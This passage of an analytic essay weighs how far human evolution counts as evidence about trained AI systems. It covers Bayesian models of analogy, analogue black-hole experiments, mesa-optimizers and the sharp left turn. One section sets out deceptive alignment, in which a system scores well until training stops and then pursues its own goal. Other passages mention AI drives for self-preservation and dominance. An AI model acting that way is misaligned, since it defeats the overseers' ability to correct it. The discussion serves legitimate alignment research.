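Estimating r is hard because it concerns the target as much as the source. A biologist could work out exactly why humans want what they want, and so identify the mechanism in the source, without learning whether the same mechanism operates in an AI system. Evidence about that has to come from AI systems or from a theory that covers them.

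Engineers who model torsion with flowing water can set r close to 1 because they have tested the equations for both. But people who know a target that well usually have other ways to predict it. People are most tempted to use an analogy when they know little about the target, and then their value for r is close to a guess. With a prior of 0.3, two people who agree about every fact of human evolution can still reach answers of 0.31 and 0.72 if one sets r at 0.02 and the other at 0.6.

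But refusing to update at all means setting r to exactly 0, which amounts to certainty that the two cases are unconnected, and ignorance of the target cannot justify certainty. If no better evidence is available, a small update is right. For example, an r of 0.05 moves a probability of 0.3 to 0.335.

The reply is correct, but it supports less than people sometimes think. Not knowing r is no reason to set it at one half. The comparison must also be able to lower the probability. If the source had lacked Q, the same r of 0.1 would have lowered the target's probability from 0.3 to 0.27. Someone who would then have dismissed the source as irrelevant is not entitled to raise the probability to 0.37 when the source supports their view.

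### What one case shows about how often something happens

One observed case is enough to refute the claim that something never happens, so it can show people who gave that thing a probability of zero that they should not have. Updating alone would not correct them, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) makes this point about scientific theories, which evidence cannot confirm if their starting probability is zero.

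How much we can learn about frequency from the case depends on how we found it. Reid's question about life on other planets is the best-studied example. Compare two hypotheses: life arises on half of all suitable planets, or on one in a thousand. If an astronomer picked a suitable planet at random and found life, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5/0.001, or 500, in favour of life being common. But nobody picked Earth at random. Observers always find themselves on a planet with life, even if it is the only one. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, therefore holds that our presence here fits rare life just as well as common life. On that view, the likelihood ratio is 1.

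We have slightly more evidence than that, because life appeared within a few hundred million years of the Earth cooling enough to support it. Earlier writers had concluded from this that the probability of life arising was almost certainly above 13%. Brewer reanalyzed the problem using a simple probabilistic model and found that their figure depended more on an assumption they had made unintentionally than on the data. He accepts life's early start as some evidence that life is common, but it doesn't rule out that life has begun only once in the universe.

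*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) reached a similar result. The choice of prior dominated the answer, and for some reasonable priors the evidence was consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life arising. One more case of life that had arisen independently of ours would be much stronger evidence that such origins are not extremely rare. Microbes on Mars would not be such a case if their ancestors had travelled there on a rock from Earth, because they would share an origin with life here.

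*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) later estimated how strongly life's early start on Earth favours the hypothesis that life arises quickly over the hypothesis that it arises slowly. It finds a Bayes factor (a likelihood ratio that averages over the details a hypothesis leaves open) of at least 3, which would raise a probability of 50% to at least 75%. The paper cautions that this result concerns only the Earth, whose early conditions may have been unique. The factor applies to other worlds only if their conditions are similar enough and last long enough, so anyone who uses it there has to supply a value for r.

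Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, calculate that the single fact that life exists on Earth only weakly limits how improbable its origin could be, and that the prior again has the strongest influence on the result. They also show that a large number of habitable worlds does not by itself imply that life is common.

Human brains are an existence proof that a base optimizer can produce a misaligned mesa-optimizer, but they are a single case, and the base optimizer was natural selection. To conclude that gradient descent can do the same, we need some connection between the two processes. The stronger conclusion that it usually does so depends on how often this happens, and we can't estimate that from one case.

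### Whether analogies confirm anything

So far the calculations have treated a fact about the source as fresh evidence. Some Bayesians, philosophers who understand evidence through the rule at the start of this section, deny that arguments by analogy can confirm their conclusions at all. In their terms, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if, given background knowledge K, learning E makes H more probable:

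P(H | E and K) > P(H | K).

The encyclopedia lists three obstacles. First, a whole argument by analogy may not be expressible as one proposition E. Second, even if it is, the facts in E are usually already known. People who hear the evolution argument, for example, have known for years that humans use contraception and enjoy sugar, so E is already part of K and adding it again does not change the probability. Third, the hypothesis is often so new that nobody has given it a prior, so the right-hand side of the inequality has no value.

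People who argue by analogy also cannot adopt another rule for raising probabilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a rule that lets people raise a probability without new evidence exposes them to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to them but together guarantee a loss.

Philosophers have found ways round this. One is to use the analogy to set a prior before any evidence comes in. Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies show a hypothesis to be serious enough to deserve a prior that later observations could update, and Bartha takes much the same view. Another is to let people revise their priors when they notice something they had overlooked, as archaeologists seem to do when they reinterpret old finds. This is realistic, but it provides no rule for calculating how far the priors should move.

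The r model belongs with these repairs. Its p has to be the probability someone would give the target if they set the source aside, and for a familiar source such as human evolution, nobody has a record of that probability. In practice, people risk counting the source twice. If a reader's 30% probability for stray goals in AI systems already partly reflects human evolution, they should not raise it to 37% when they hear the comparison spelled out.

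Some analogies produce new evidence because researchers can experiment on the source. There is a separate debate about whether those experiments confirm anything about the target.

### Black holes in the laboratory

In 1975 Stephen Hawking published a calculation predicting that black holes give off faint thermal radiation. Most theoretical physicists accept his result, but the radiation is far too weak to detect against the cosmic microwave background. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying an analogue in fluids. Water speeds up as it drains from a bath. If at some point it began to flow faster than sound, noise from beyond that point could not travel back upstream, just as light cannot leave a black hole. Physicists call such a system a "dumb hole", in the sense of mute. The equations for sound in the fluid have the same form as those in Hawking's calculation, and they predict a corresponding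 radiation of sound.

In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported signs of Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that can behave like a fluid. He described such work as "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction". The physicist Daniel Harlow said that the experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, analysed the dispute with a model that resembles the r model but has more parts. It contains four statements, each of which may be true or false:

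- E: the laboratory experiment shows the predicted effect.
- A: the physicists' model of the laboratory fluid is adequate.
- M: the physicists' model of the black hole is adequate.
- X: physics at extremely high frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation.

X is the possible link between the two systems. Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to waves so short that known physics may not apply to them. The fluid calculation has the same flaw, since it relies on sound waves much shorter than the distance between molecules. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gave theoretical reasons to think that, under certain conditions, the details at those scales hardly affect the radiation in either system. Philosophers call this a universality argument, because the effect would then appear in systems made of different stuff.

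Without X or some other uncertain assumption in common, E leaves the probability of M unchanged. This holds even though the two sets of equations match exactly. With X in the model, the experiment raises the probability of M by:

x(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀)(α − β) / [xα + (1 − x)β].

Here x is the prior probability of X. M has probability m₁ if X is true and m₀ if it is false, and E has probability α if X is true and β if it is false. The rise is positive whenever X makes both M and E more probable and x is strictly between 0 and 1. This supports the reply that some update is right even when the link is doubtful.

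The formula also shows that the rise is zero if the link is already certain (x = 1), because the experiment can't make X any more probable. Dardashti and colleagues use this to set aside trivial common ground, such as the fact that black holes and fluids exist in a space with the same number of dimensions. Everyone is already sure of that, so it transmits no noticeable support. For the same reason, someone who wants to use human evolution as this kind of evidence needs a counterpart to X, a statement that is still in doubt and would make stray goals more likely in both evolved creatures and trained systems. The statement that both are optimization processes doesn't qualify, because it is not in enough doubt.

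Successful experiments on more kinds of dumb hole increase the support, but only up to a limit. Suppose x = 0.6, m₁ = 0.9 and m₀ = 0.1, and each successful experiment is 1.9 times as probable if X is true as if it is false. (Dardashti and colleagues use the same 1.9, and the same gap of 0.8 between m₁ and m₀, in one of their illustrations.) The probability of M starts at 0.58. One experiment raises it to 0.69, a second kind to 0.78, a third to 0.83 and a fourth to 0.86. Further experiments cannot raise it above m₁, which is 0.9, because they can at most make X certain, and the black-hole model might still be wrong for some other reason.

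The r model is flawed because it has no such ceiling. It assumes that a shared mechanism completely determines the target's outcome, so enough agreeing sources push the probability towards 1. In practice, a target can share the mechanism but also contain something that blocks it. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) stressed how quickly confirmation can grow as physicists observe the effect in different media. This rapid growth is compatible with a ceiling because most of it comes from the first few experiments.

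They also find that if X is more likely true than false, an experiment on the laboratory system supports the black-hole model less when physicists are already more confident in their model of that system. This is because a result that everyone expected from the laboratory system is weak evidence for anything further. All else being equal, an experiment on superfluid helium-3, whose basic physics is less well understood, would be more informative about black holes than one on a Bose-Einstein condensate.

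### The charge of begging the question

In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) deny that dumb holes can confirm or disconfirm, even slightly, that black holes radiate. They grant that physicists understand the laboratory fluids well, and they accept Steinhauer's result for the sake of argument. They object that nobody has tested whether the model behind Hawking's calculation describes real black holes, which is why physicists turned to analogues in the first place. An argument that assumes the model is adequate therefore assumes what it was meant to show.

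They distinguish the claim that anything the current theory describes accurately will give off the radiation from the claim that actual black holes do. Dumb holes can support the first claim, but only the second is about black holes themselves. They add that Unruh and Schützhold's argument relies on an assumption that conflicts with relativity at very small scales, and that ordinary experiments have made this assumption look unlikely.

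This charge of circularity is too strong against the probabilistic version. Dardashti and colleagues assign a probability to the black-hole model's adequacy, rather than assuming it, and calculate how that probability changes. But the objection does apply to one of their inputs, the gap between m₁ and m₀, which represents how far the truth of X would bear on real black holes. That number comes from theory, and no experiment on a fluid can check it. This is another form of the difficulty with r. Dardashti and colleagues concede part of this when they write that their first result shows the argument to be consistent but does not validate it.

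*On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* restates the charge as rule circularity, which means relying on a rule of inference to defend that same rule. To get from fluids to black holes, a physicist has to assume that nature is uniform across accessible and inaccessible kinds of system, which is what is in doubt. Whether this ruins the argument depends on how much the critic doubts. A sceptic about all inference from the observed to the unobserved would object to ordinary experiments too. Researchers who squeeze and heat iron in a laboratory to learn about the Earth's core also use a sample to stand in for something nobody can reach. Few people object, because there is good independent reason to think that the core is largely iron. Crowther and colleagues want an equally good reason in the case of black holes.

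This treatment doesn't suit every physical analogue. *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?* (2019) discusses droplets that bounce on a vibrating fluid and behave in some ways like quantum particles. The paper distinguishes an analogue simulation, where a universality argument could connect source and target, from an analogue illustration, and argues that it is much less clear how an illustration could confirm anything.

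*What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) doubts that the dumb holes have passed this test. Without a suitable result showing that the effect is robust, their defenders may have to admit that there are no examples yet of this special kind of confirmation. They could instead accept that the support for robustness is thin and still claim some confirmation. This position is coherent, but it commits them to a small value for the link between fluids and black holes until someone finds evidence for a larger one.

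## Human evolution as evidence about the goals of trained AI systems

Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet hardly anyone wants to spread genes for its own sake. Alignment writers have drawn three conclusions of increasing strength from this: that a trained AI system *can* have a goal other than its training objective, that trained systems *often will*, and that they *almost surely will*. The human example supports these conclusions to very different degrees.

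### How the conclusion grew stronger

*Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay by Yudkowsky, asks why humans have any motive except inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including copies carried by relatives. If that were their only motive, women past menopause, for example, would look after their grandchildren until illness made them a net drain on resources, and would then kill themselves. Part of the answer is that humans have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, so evolution could not have built their motives around that concept.

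Arbital turned human evolution into a warning about AI. In its account, the first human brains pursued goals that went along well with reproduction, which is why selection favoured them. People then began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and their goals no longer went along reliably with reproduction. Arbital therefore wanted at least one of four things to be true wherever anyone puts a system under pressure to perform:

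- the pressure is too weak to create a daemon;
- the system is too simple to contain one;
- the AI applying the pressure understands the danger well enough to avoid creating one;
- any reasoning system that the AI creates shares its goals and safety properties.

These precautions make sense even if daemons are merely possible. Arbital also warned against taking comfort in humans being kinder than natural selection, because this gives no reason to expect that a daemon arising from an AI would be kind.

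Hubinger and colleagues, who offered evolution as an illustration and a partial existence proof, also used it to explain two mechanisms. One concerns when a base optimizer will produce something that has goals at all. Suppose training has a fixed budget of P units of effort, and the system will face N kinds of situation that each call for different behaviour. The base optimizer can spend the whole budget on rules of thumb, which gives each situation P/N. Or it can spend f(x) on building a system that searches for good actions itself, with x units of effort each time. Each situation then gets:

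(P − f(x))/N + x.

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 and building a searching system with x = 20 uses up 400 of it. With ten kinds of situation, rules of thumb get 100 units each and the searching system gets 60 + 20 = 80. With a hundred kinds, rules of thumb get 10 and the searching system gets 6 + 20 = 26. Varied surroundings therefore favour mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why plants get by on simple rules while humans, who can search for actions, cope well in situations their ancestors never met. They describe their model as a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

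The other mechanism affects which goals such a system acquires. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas disliking pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Hubinger and colleagues expect a similar pressure towards convenient substitute goals, or proxies, when AI systems train in complex environments. But they call their work speculative and leave open whether advanced systems will contain mesa-optimizers.

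Yudkowsky (2022) went much further in *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In point 16, he wrote that even very hard training on an exact loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, does not make an AI go on pursuing that loss function in new circumstances. His evidence was that this happened with humans, "the only case we know about". He also saw deep theoretical reasons to expect it again, because the first well-scoring systems that a limited search finds will not have the goal that training rewards.

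He then used the point to dismiss proposals that assume enough training on a simple concept will produce perfect inner alignment. One counterexample is enough to challenge that assumption, but predicting that the same thing will happen again, as he does, requires much more evidence.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the argument in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter uses evolution to warn people who think that selecting AIs for friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement. They guess that today's AIs are acquiring strange impulses, a bit like a squirrel's, and think it fairly likely that a superintelligence would inherit messy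 goals from such a stage.

They present the squirrel as only one way this could happen. Their deeper point is that "things are going to get complex and go off the rails", probably even with methods that have no direct parallel in biology. Because this conclusion also covers those methods, most of the support for it has to come from something other than an analogy to biology.

Dan Hendrycks makes a different argument from evolution, which Boudry and Friederich discuss in *The Selfish Machine*. He claims that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. He is predicting the effects of competition among AIs, whereas the daemon argument compares evolution with training, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

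### The comparison in two columns

| Natural selection and humans (source) | AI training and trained systems (target) |
|---|---|
| selection responds to reproduction, not to motives | gradient descent responds to scores on outputs, not to goals |
| change comes in small steps from what already exists | change comes in small steps from what already exists |
| humans now live in conditions unlike those that shaped them | people use systems in conditions unlike training |
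| selection acts on DNA, which builds a brain indirectly | gradient descent changes the network's settings directly |
| the signal is sparse: who leaves descendants | developers can score billions of separate outputs |
| early humans had no concept of genetic fitness | systems can learn about their objective from their data |
| nobody chose what selection would favour | developers choose the objective and can revise it |
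| humans have goals other than fitness | *systems may have goals other than the training objective (inferred)* |

The first three rows make up the positive analogy, and the next four make up the negative analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on the first row. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's supplement, they describe both processes as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", but they accept that the processes also differ.

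The first step in the relevance checklist is to state the inferred feature precisely. In this analogy, the feature is that a system, in circumstances unlike its training, competently pursues a goal that makes it score badly on the training objective. The human counterpart is a couple who skilfully use contraception to have more time and money for other things.

The next step in the checklist is to explain why humans evolved goals other than genetic fitness. There are at least three good explanations. Natural selection acted only on results, so any motive that led to as many descendants did equally well. Early humans could not have wanted genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. DNA had to specify the brain indirectly, which favoured goals that were simple to describe. Only the first of these causes clearly operates in AI training.

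This is a serious problem for the analogy, because either of the other two causes might have given humans stray goals without the first. If a car with an empty tank and a weak battery does not start, that is poor evidence about whether the battery alone would have stopped it. Similarly, the human case shows what several causes did together, but not how much the shared cause does by itself.

The conclusion that a trained system *can* have a stray goal holds despite the differences in the table. Gradient descent scores outputs, however many it scores, so none of those differences completely removes the cause it shares with evolution. Human evolution also provides a real case of what would otherwise be a purely theoretical argument. Refuting the conclusion would require showing that gradient descent never produces such systems, which no number of well-behaved systems could prove.

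The claim that trained systems *often will* have stray goals is much harder to support. Frequent scoring, direct adjustment and access to the relevant concepts could each make stray goals rarer, and we can't measure their effect from the human case. Other animals add little evidence, because they also lack the concept of fitness and the same natural selection shaped them all. Counting a thousand species would teach us more about natural selection but hardly anything about gradient descent. Finding that stray goals are rare across many trained systems would refute the claim.

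The claim that trained systems *almost surely will* have stray goals requires every difference in the table to be nearly irrelevant. It also requires that developers gain almost nothing from being able to choose the objective, look at the results and try again. A modest number of capable systems that kept to their objective in unfamiliar circumstances would be strong evidence against the claim.

### Whether selection had a target

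The evolution argument usually assumes that natural selection optimized humans for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness. Critics answer that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Suppose a breeder who likes light moths has 50 light ones and 50 dark ones, and lets all the light ones breed but only 25 of the dark ones. If each breeding moth leaves ten offspring, the light moths average ten and the dark moths five. Those averages are the fitness of the two types, but the breeder selected for colour.

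The traits that natural selection favours can also change. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees, and light ones spread again when the air became cleaner. Both times, the favoured colour had the higher fitness by definition.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist notes that one could argue that farmers don't "really" breed cows for milk, since they too are breeding them for fitness. If we describe natural selection as we describe the farmer's breeding, it shaped humans to mate, hunt, gather, acquire allies and avoid disease. People still want most of these things, so they look much closer to what evolution selected for than if we say it selected only for fitness.

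This reply is weak because someone can nearly always find such a description afterwards. If the maze network heads for red objects instead of doors, we can say that training selected for approaching red objects and succeeded. But developers who wanted it to find doors needed to know beforehand which description of the training would predict what the network did next.

The optimist claims that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about gene frequencies. The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could have predicted this, but expects that they would also predict AI systems with goals that humans have no words for. Human evolution cannot settle this dispute, because no such observers recorded a forecast.

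The objection still weakens the strongest conclusion. Yudkowsky's point 16 treats human evolution as a long period of training on one exact and simple objective. If selection kept favouring different traits as climate, predators and rivals changed, human evolution is weaker evidence about that kind of training. A defender can correctly reply that reproduction was the standard throughout, even though the traits that served it varied. But that standard never specified which traits were right, which makes evolution an unusually uninformative form of training.

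### A genome is a plan for a brain

Natural selection changed the frequencies of genes and never adjusted a finished mind. The genes guided the growth of brains, and each brain then learned for decades from its surroundings. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a January 2026 post that attacks the whole comparison, emphasizes this difference. A training run produces an actual AI, whereas evolution produces a general type of organism. The closest equivalent of a genome is the design that developers fix before training, such as the layout of the network and the settings of the learning procedure, and nobody expects that design alone to give an AI the right goals.

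According to the post, it may be impossible to write a genome that makes every adult want something highly abstract, whatever their upbringing. If so, evolution's failure to do this shows only that the task was too hard for a genome. Brains that want such things are clearly possible, and gradient descent works on the "brain" itself rather than on a genome. The human case is therefore, according to the post, extremely weak evidence that training will fail.

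How closely human evolution resembles AI training depends partly on how much of the mind the genome specifies, which is unsettled. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) asked how the two processes compare. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime, which would make human learning the closer comparison with AI training. He added that another school of thought, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, puts less weight on learning within a lifetime, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to that school. If that school is right, the genome specifies more of the mind, and evolution differs less from AI training.

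In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than evolution. He answers that readers who say this give a lot of weight to cases where no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little to the one case where one did.

This reply is weak. Being the only case of its kind makes human evolution more valuable as evidence if it is relevant, but doesn't show that it is relevant. In the r model, observing a single source does not change r. Hubinger and colleagues, who think inner alignment is a serious problem, treat the bottleneck as a real difference. They argue that having to fit a brain's design into DNA favours compact designs, and that a mesa-optimizer is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. The bottleneck may therefore have made humans more likely to have goals of their own, and made those goals more likely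 to be simple.

### Whether early humans could have wanted fitness

A system can only have goals about things it can represent. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, nothing early humans saw or heard would have let them infer that DNA exists, or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To want fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of both, which would have taken up far more of the genome than a liking for food or a dislike of pain, because these relate directly to the senses.

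Many AI systems learn from a large body of human writing, so they will probably encounter descriptions of what their developers want, and perhaps of the training itself. Gradient descent may therefore be able to attach a system's goals to a concept the system already has. Natural selection could not do this with human motives, because no human had the relevant concept.

Defenders of the analogy have a good reply, because people now have the concept of genetic fitness. A man who understands genetics knows that he could have dozens more biological children with little effort by donating sperm, yet very few men donate for that reason. So a mind can understand the standard that shaped it without being motivated to meet it.

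But those men learned about genetics long after selection had shaped their motives. Selection has had only a few generations to favour people who understand fitness and want it. Training can continue after a system has learned what its developers want, so human evolution provides almost no evidence about this stage of training.

The theoretical reply is stronger. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three ways in which training could end up reflecting the base objective in a mesa-optimizer:

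- The objective becomes the system's own goal.
- The system represents the objective as a fact about the world, and its goal changes so that it points to that representation.
- The system represents the objective in the same way but keeps a different goal.

In the last case, a system that expects training to change its goal has a reason to score well until training stops. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They illustrate it with a system that wants to reach corner B of a grid when training rewards corner A. There are five rounds, and training can change the system after each of the first two but not later. If the system goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three.

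AI systems that learn what their developers want will not necessarily want it too. But Hubinger and colleagues reached this conclusion by reasoning directly about mesa-optimizers, rather than from human evolution. We cannot learn from the human case which of the three outcomes is most common, because early humans had no concept of fitness for selection to work with.

### Whether humans are a success by evolution's standard

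Some critics accept the comparison and argue that it is encouraging. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures evolution's success by the number of copies of the genes that define humans. By that measure humans are enormously successful, because there are billions of them. Human extinction, the outcome feared from AI, would correspond to a count of zero, but human intelligence raised the count.

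The post also argues that if intelligent species commonly ruined themselves because their goals had strayed, we should find signs of it in the historical record, such as the remains of intelligent dinosaurs or sunken cities built by whales. It notes that we find no such signs.

Humanity's survival so far proves little, because we know of only one species that ever built cities. Suppose one hypothesis gives such a species a 10% chance of ruin by now and another gives it 50%. The survival of a single species then favours the safer hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Even that overstates the evidence, because anyone who examines the record must belong to a species that has survived so far. Life on Earth is weak evidence about life elsewhere for the same reason.

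*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a more careful case that humans are partly aligned with what selection favours. It disputes a passage in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which grants that people may care about passing on some of their traits but doubts that they care about genes. Biologists use "gene" both for a unit of heredity and for a stretch of DNA, and selection works on the unit of heredity. An animal that kept several spare copies of its genome in every cell would have more DNA with almost no disadvantage, but it would not be fitter. So people who want children who take after them already want something close to what selection rewards.

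The author also suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because people with other interests built the industrial civilization that fed so many. One commenter on the post praised the distinction between traits and molecules but rejected this suggestion, asking how anyone could define or measure such an effect. The commenter wrote that the number of babies people have is easy to measure, and that it is far better than chance and far worse than the optimum. The author agreed that the suggestion was the most speculative argument in the post.

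The disagreement is largely about how to measure success. The human population is huge, but many people deliberately have fewer children than they could raise, and both facts are compatible with every theory of human motives. The commenter would probably call an AI "inner misaligned" if it related to its training signal as humans relate to reproduction, but thought the analogy was a poor guide on this point. Developers who want a system to pursue their objective would hardly be satisfied with a result far below the optimum, although such a result could still be very far from extinction.

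### The argument without evolution

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* agrees to some extent with the conclusion that people usually draw from evolution, and does not claim that AI is safe. It fully accepts the weakest version of the argument, which is that when a process selects things by some criterion, the results can have goals other than fulfilling that criterion. It cites Hubinger and colleagues as an example of this version. It argues that the comparison is too weak to support stronger claims, particularly now that researchers can study AI systems directly.

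The author also objects to keeping the comparison just to explain the danger. A comparison accurate enough to explain how AI training works should also be accurate enough to prove the stronger conclusion, and this one is not. Using it anyway leaves listeners believing they understand something when they do not. When a friend asked for a better analogy, the author had none to offer, and took this as a reason to do without one. Nothing in daily life resembles how rockets move in space, so someone learning about it may have to do so without an analogy.

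One commenter thought it unfair to speak of "the evolution argument" because, in their view, the real argument is abstract and doesn't mention evolution. A large network has a vast number of parameters, and people can train it to a low loss without knowing how it achieves that loss. They therefore can't confidently predict how it will behave in unfamiliar circumstances without studying it further. The commenter saw evolution as perhaps the central evidence for this argument, but not the only evidence.

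Hubinger and colleagues give an example that doesn't rely on evolution. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the system scores only when the lamp is lit. A system whose objective is to light the lamp and a system whose objective is to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The training data contain enough information to tell the two objectives apart, because the score comes when the lamp lights, ten seconds after the press. But training selects systems by their behavior, so it cannot favor one of these systems over the other.

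*AGI Ruin* gives a reason why goals might be harder to correct than beliefs. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which raise the loss, so training tends to remove it. But a goal that matches the training objective in every training situation never raises the loss, even if the two differ greatly elsewhere. *AGI Ruin* applies this argument to both natural selection and gradient descent, so evolution is one instance of a more general claim.

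The abstract argument is better than the analogy because anyone can evaluate it by considering trained systems directly. It shows that a good training score leaves the system's goal uncertain, but not that the goal will probably be wrong. That depends on which of the equally high-scoring goals training tends to produce.

Hubinger and colleagues fill this gap with a counting argument. Many objectives fit the training data but only a few match the base objective everywhere, so they expect most mesa-optimizers that do well in training to be misaligned. This argument works only if gradient descent is about equally likely to find any objective that fits, and it may strongly favour some of them. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect it to favour simple solutions, which they think will usually lead to a misaligned goal because there are so many simple misaligned goals.

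The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* also assumes that training favors simple solutions, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The optimist argues that developers can supply as much supervision as they like, and that billions of scored examples rule out most strange solutions. For a network trained to predict text, the simplest solution that fits so many examples may just be a good predictor of text, with no other goals. The pessimist points out that developers then train the network further with rewards, and that it seems to behave well because they selected it for seeming to behave well.

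Human evolution can't settle this disagreement, because the dispute is about which solutions gradient descent tends to find when it has a great deal of feedback, and natural selection had very little.

### Where a defender and a critic part

In the r model, the remaining disagreement is about the value of r. Let Q be the feature from the checklist, a goal that leads to bad scores in unfamiliar circumstances. Suppose both sides give a future AI system a probability of p = 0.5 of having Q before they consider the evidence from humans, and agree that humans have Q. The defender thinks there is an even chance that a single mechanism determines whether Q is present in both cases, so r = 0.5. The critic thinks that DNA and the missing concept explain most of what happened to humans, and sets r at 0.05. All these values are illustrative.

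| | r | Probability that the system has Q | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 3 |
| Critic | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, or about 0.53 | 1.1 |

Neither result is close to "almost surely". To reach 95% from p = 0.5, the defender would need r = 0.9, which assumes that the four differences in the table hardly matter. Starting from p = 0.9, r = 0.5 would be enough, but then the abstract argument, or some other reason for pessimism, has already made the conclusion very likely, and evolution adds only five percentage points.

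A value of r nearer the critic's seems easier to justify for the claim that trained systems will often have stray goals. Human evolution and AI training do share a cause, but two other causes that AI training may lack could have been enough to produce the human result. Setting r at zero would still be wrong, because nobody has shown that those two causes alone produced the human result.

The same restraint applies to people who call human evolution a success. If humans lacked Q, the defender's probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, but the critic's would fall only to 0.475.

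## Human evolution as evidence for a sudden jump in AI capabilities

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain. The brain has hardly changed in the last 100,000 years or so, yet in that time humans have gone from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons. Some alignment researchers take this contrast as a warning that an AI system might also start gaining abilities much faster than its training can add them.

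Soares (2022) predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* that at some point an AI will start to work well far outside the situations it trained in, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn. He supports both parts of the prediction with human history. Humans reached the moon even though none of their ancestors survived by being good at rocket engineering, and people who understand genetic fitness still do not pursue it for its own sake.

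Soares doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, since humans overtook the other animals without redesigning their brains. He also has an argument that doesn't rely on evolution, similar to the one in *AGI Ruin* that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. He uses the human example mainly to show that the change can be sudden. Humans with machines abruptly surpassed every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He mentions that sceptics attribute this to the invention of culture, which AI systems could not repeat, but he declines to argue the point.

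### Pope's explanation of the human jump

The AI researcher Quintin Pope developed the sceptics' answer in detail in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope describes evolution as a process on two levels. Each animal's brain learns throughout its life, while natural selection slowly changes the genes from one generation to the next. Offspring don't inherit what their parents' brains learned, so the species improves only as fast as its genes do, however well each brain learns.

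Culture let each human generation pass on part of what it learned. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. That comes to more than 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. The estimate is crude because it treats every update as equally valuable, but the jump would still be large if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

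On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the jump came when a huge amount of learning stopped going to waste. To waste learning on that scale, AI developers would have to train millions of small models from scratch, delete them all, slightly adjust the starting design and begin again. Instead, they put most of their computing power into one large training run, in which learning accumulates throughout.

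Developers also waste some computing power by training each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much as the one before. If the factor were ten, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% as much computing power as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + …), so even perfect reuse would add little.

According to Pope, a developer who wanted a jump with the same cause as the human one would have to:

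1. deliberately create a very obvious inner optimizer whose own training signal includes nothing about human values or objectives;
2. give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has;
3. let it run freely, without supervision, limits or intervention by the outer optimizer.

The "inner optimizer" here is the brain's learning process, not the intelligence it produces. Pope compares a developer who copies evolution's setup to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about their own cars from this.

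He makes a related objection to the alignment half of the conjecture. Brains learn throughout life, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. They are not, as people often say, a single system that was trained in the ancestral environment and went astray when "deployed" in the modern one. Similarly, if a developer trains one network on chess and a fresh copy of it on poker, the two will behave differently, but this is no evidence about what the chess network would do in an unfamiliar chess position.

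### Whether culture is the whole explanation

Other animals also pass on what they learn. Some birds teach their young to find food, and primates and whales learn from one another. One commenter on Pope's post argued that passing on learning is so useful that it has evolved many times, so it cannot be what was unprecedented about human evolution.

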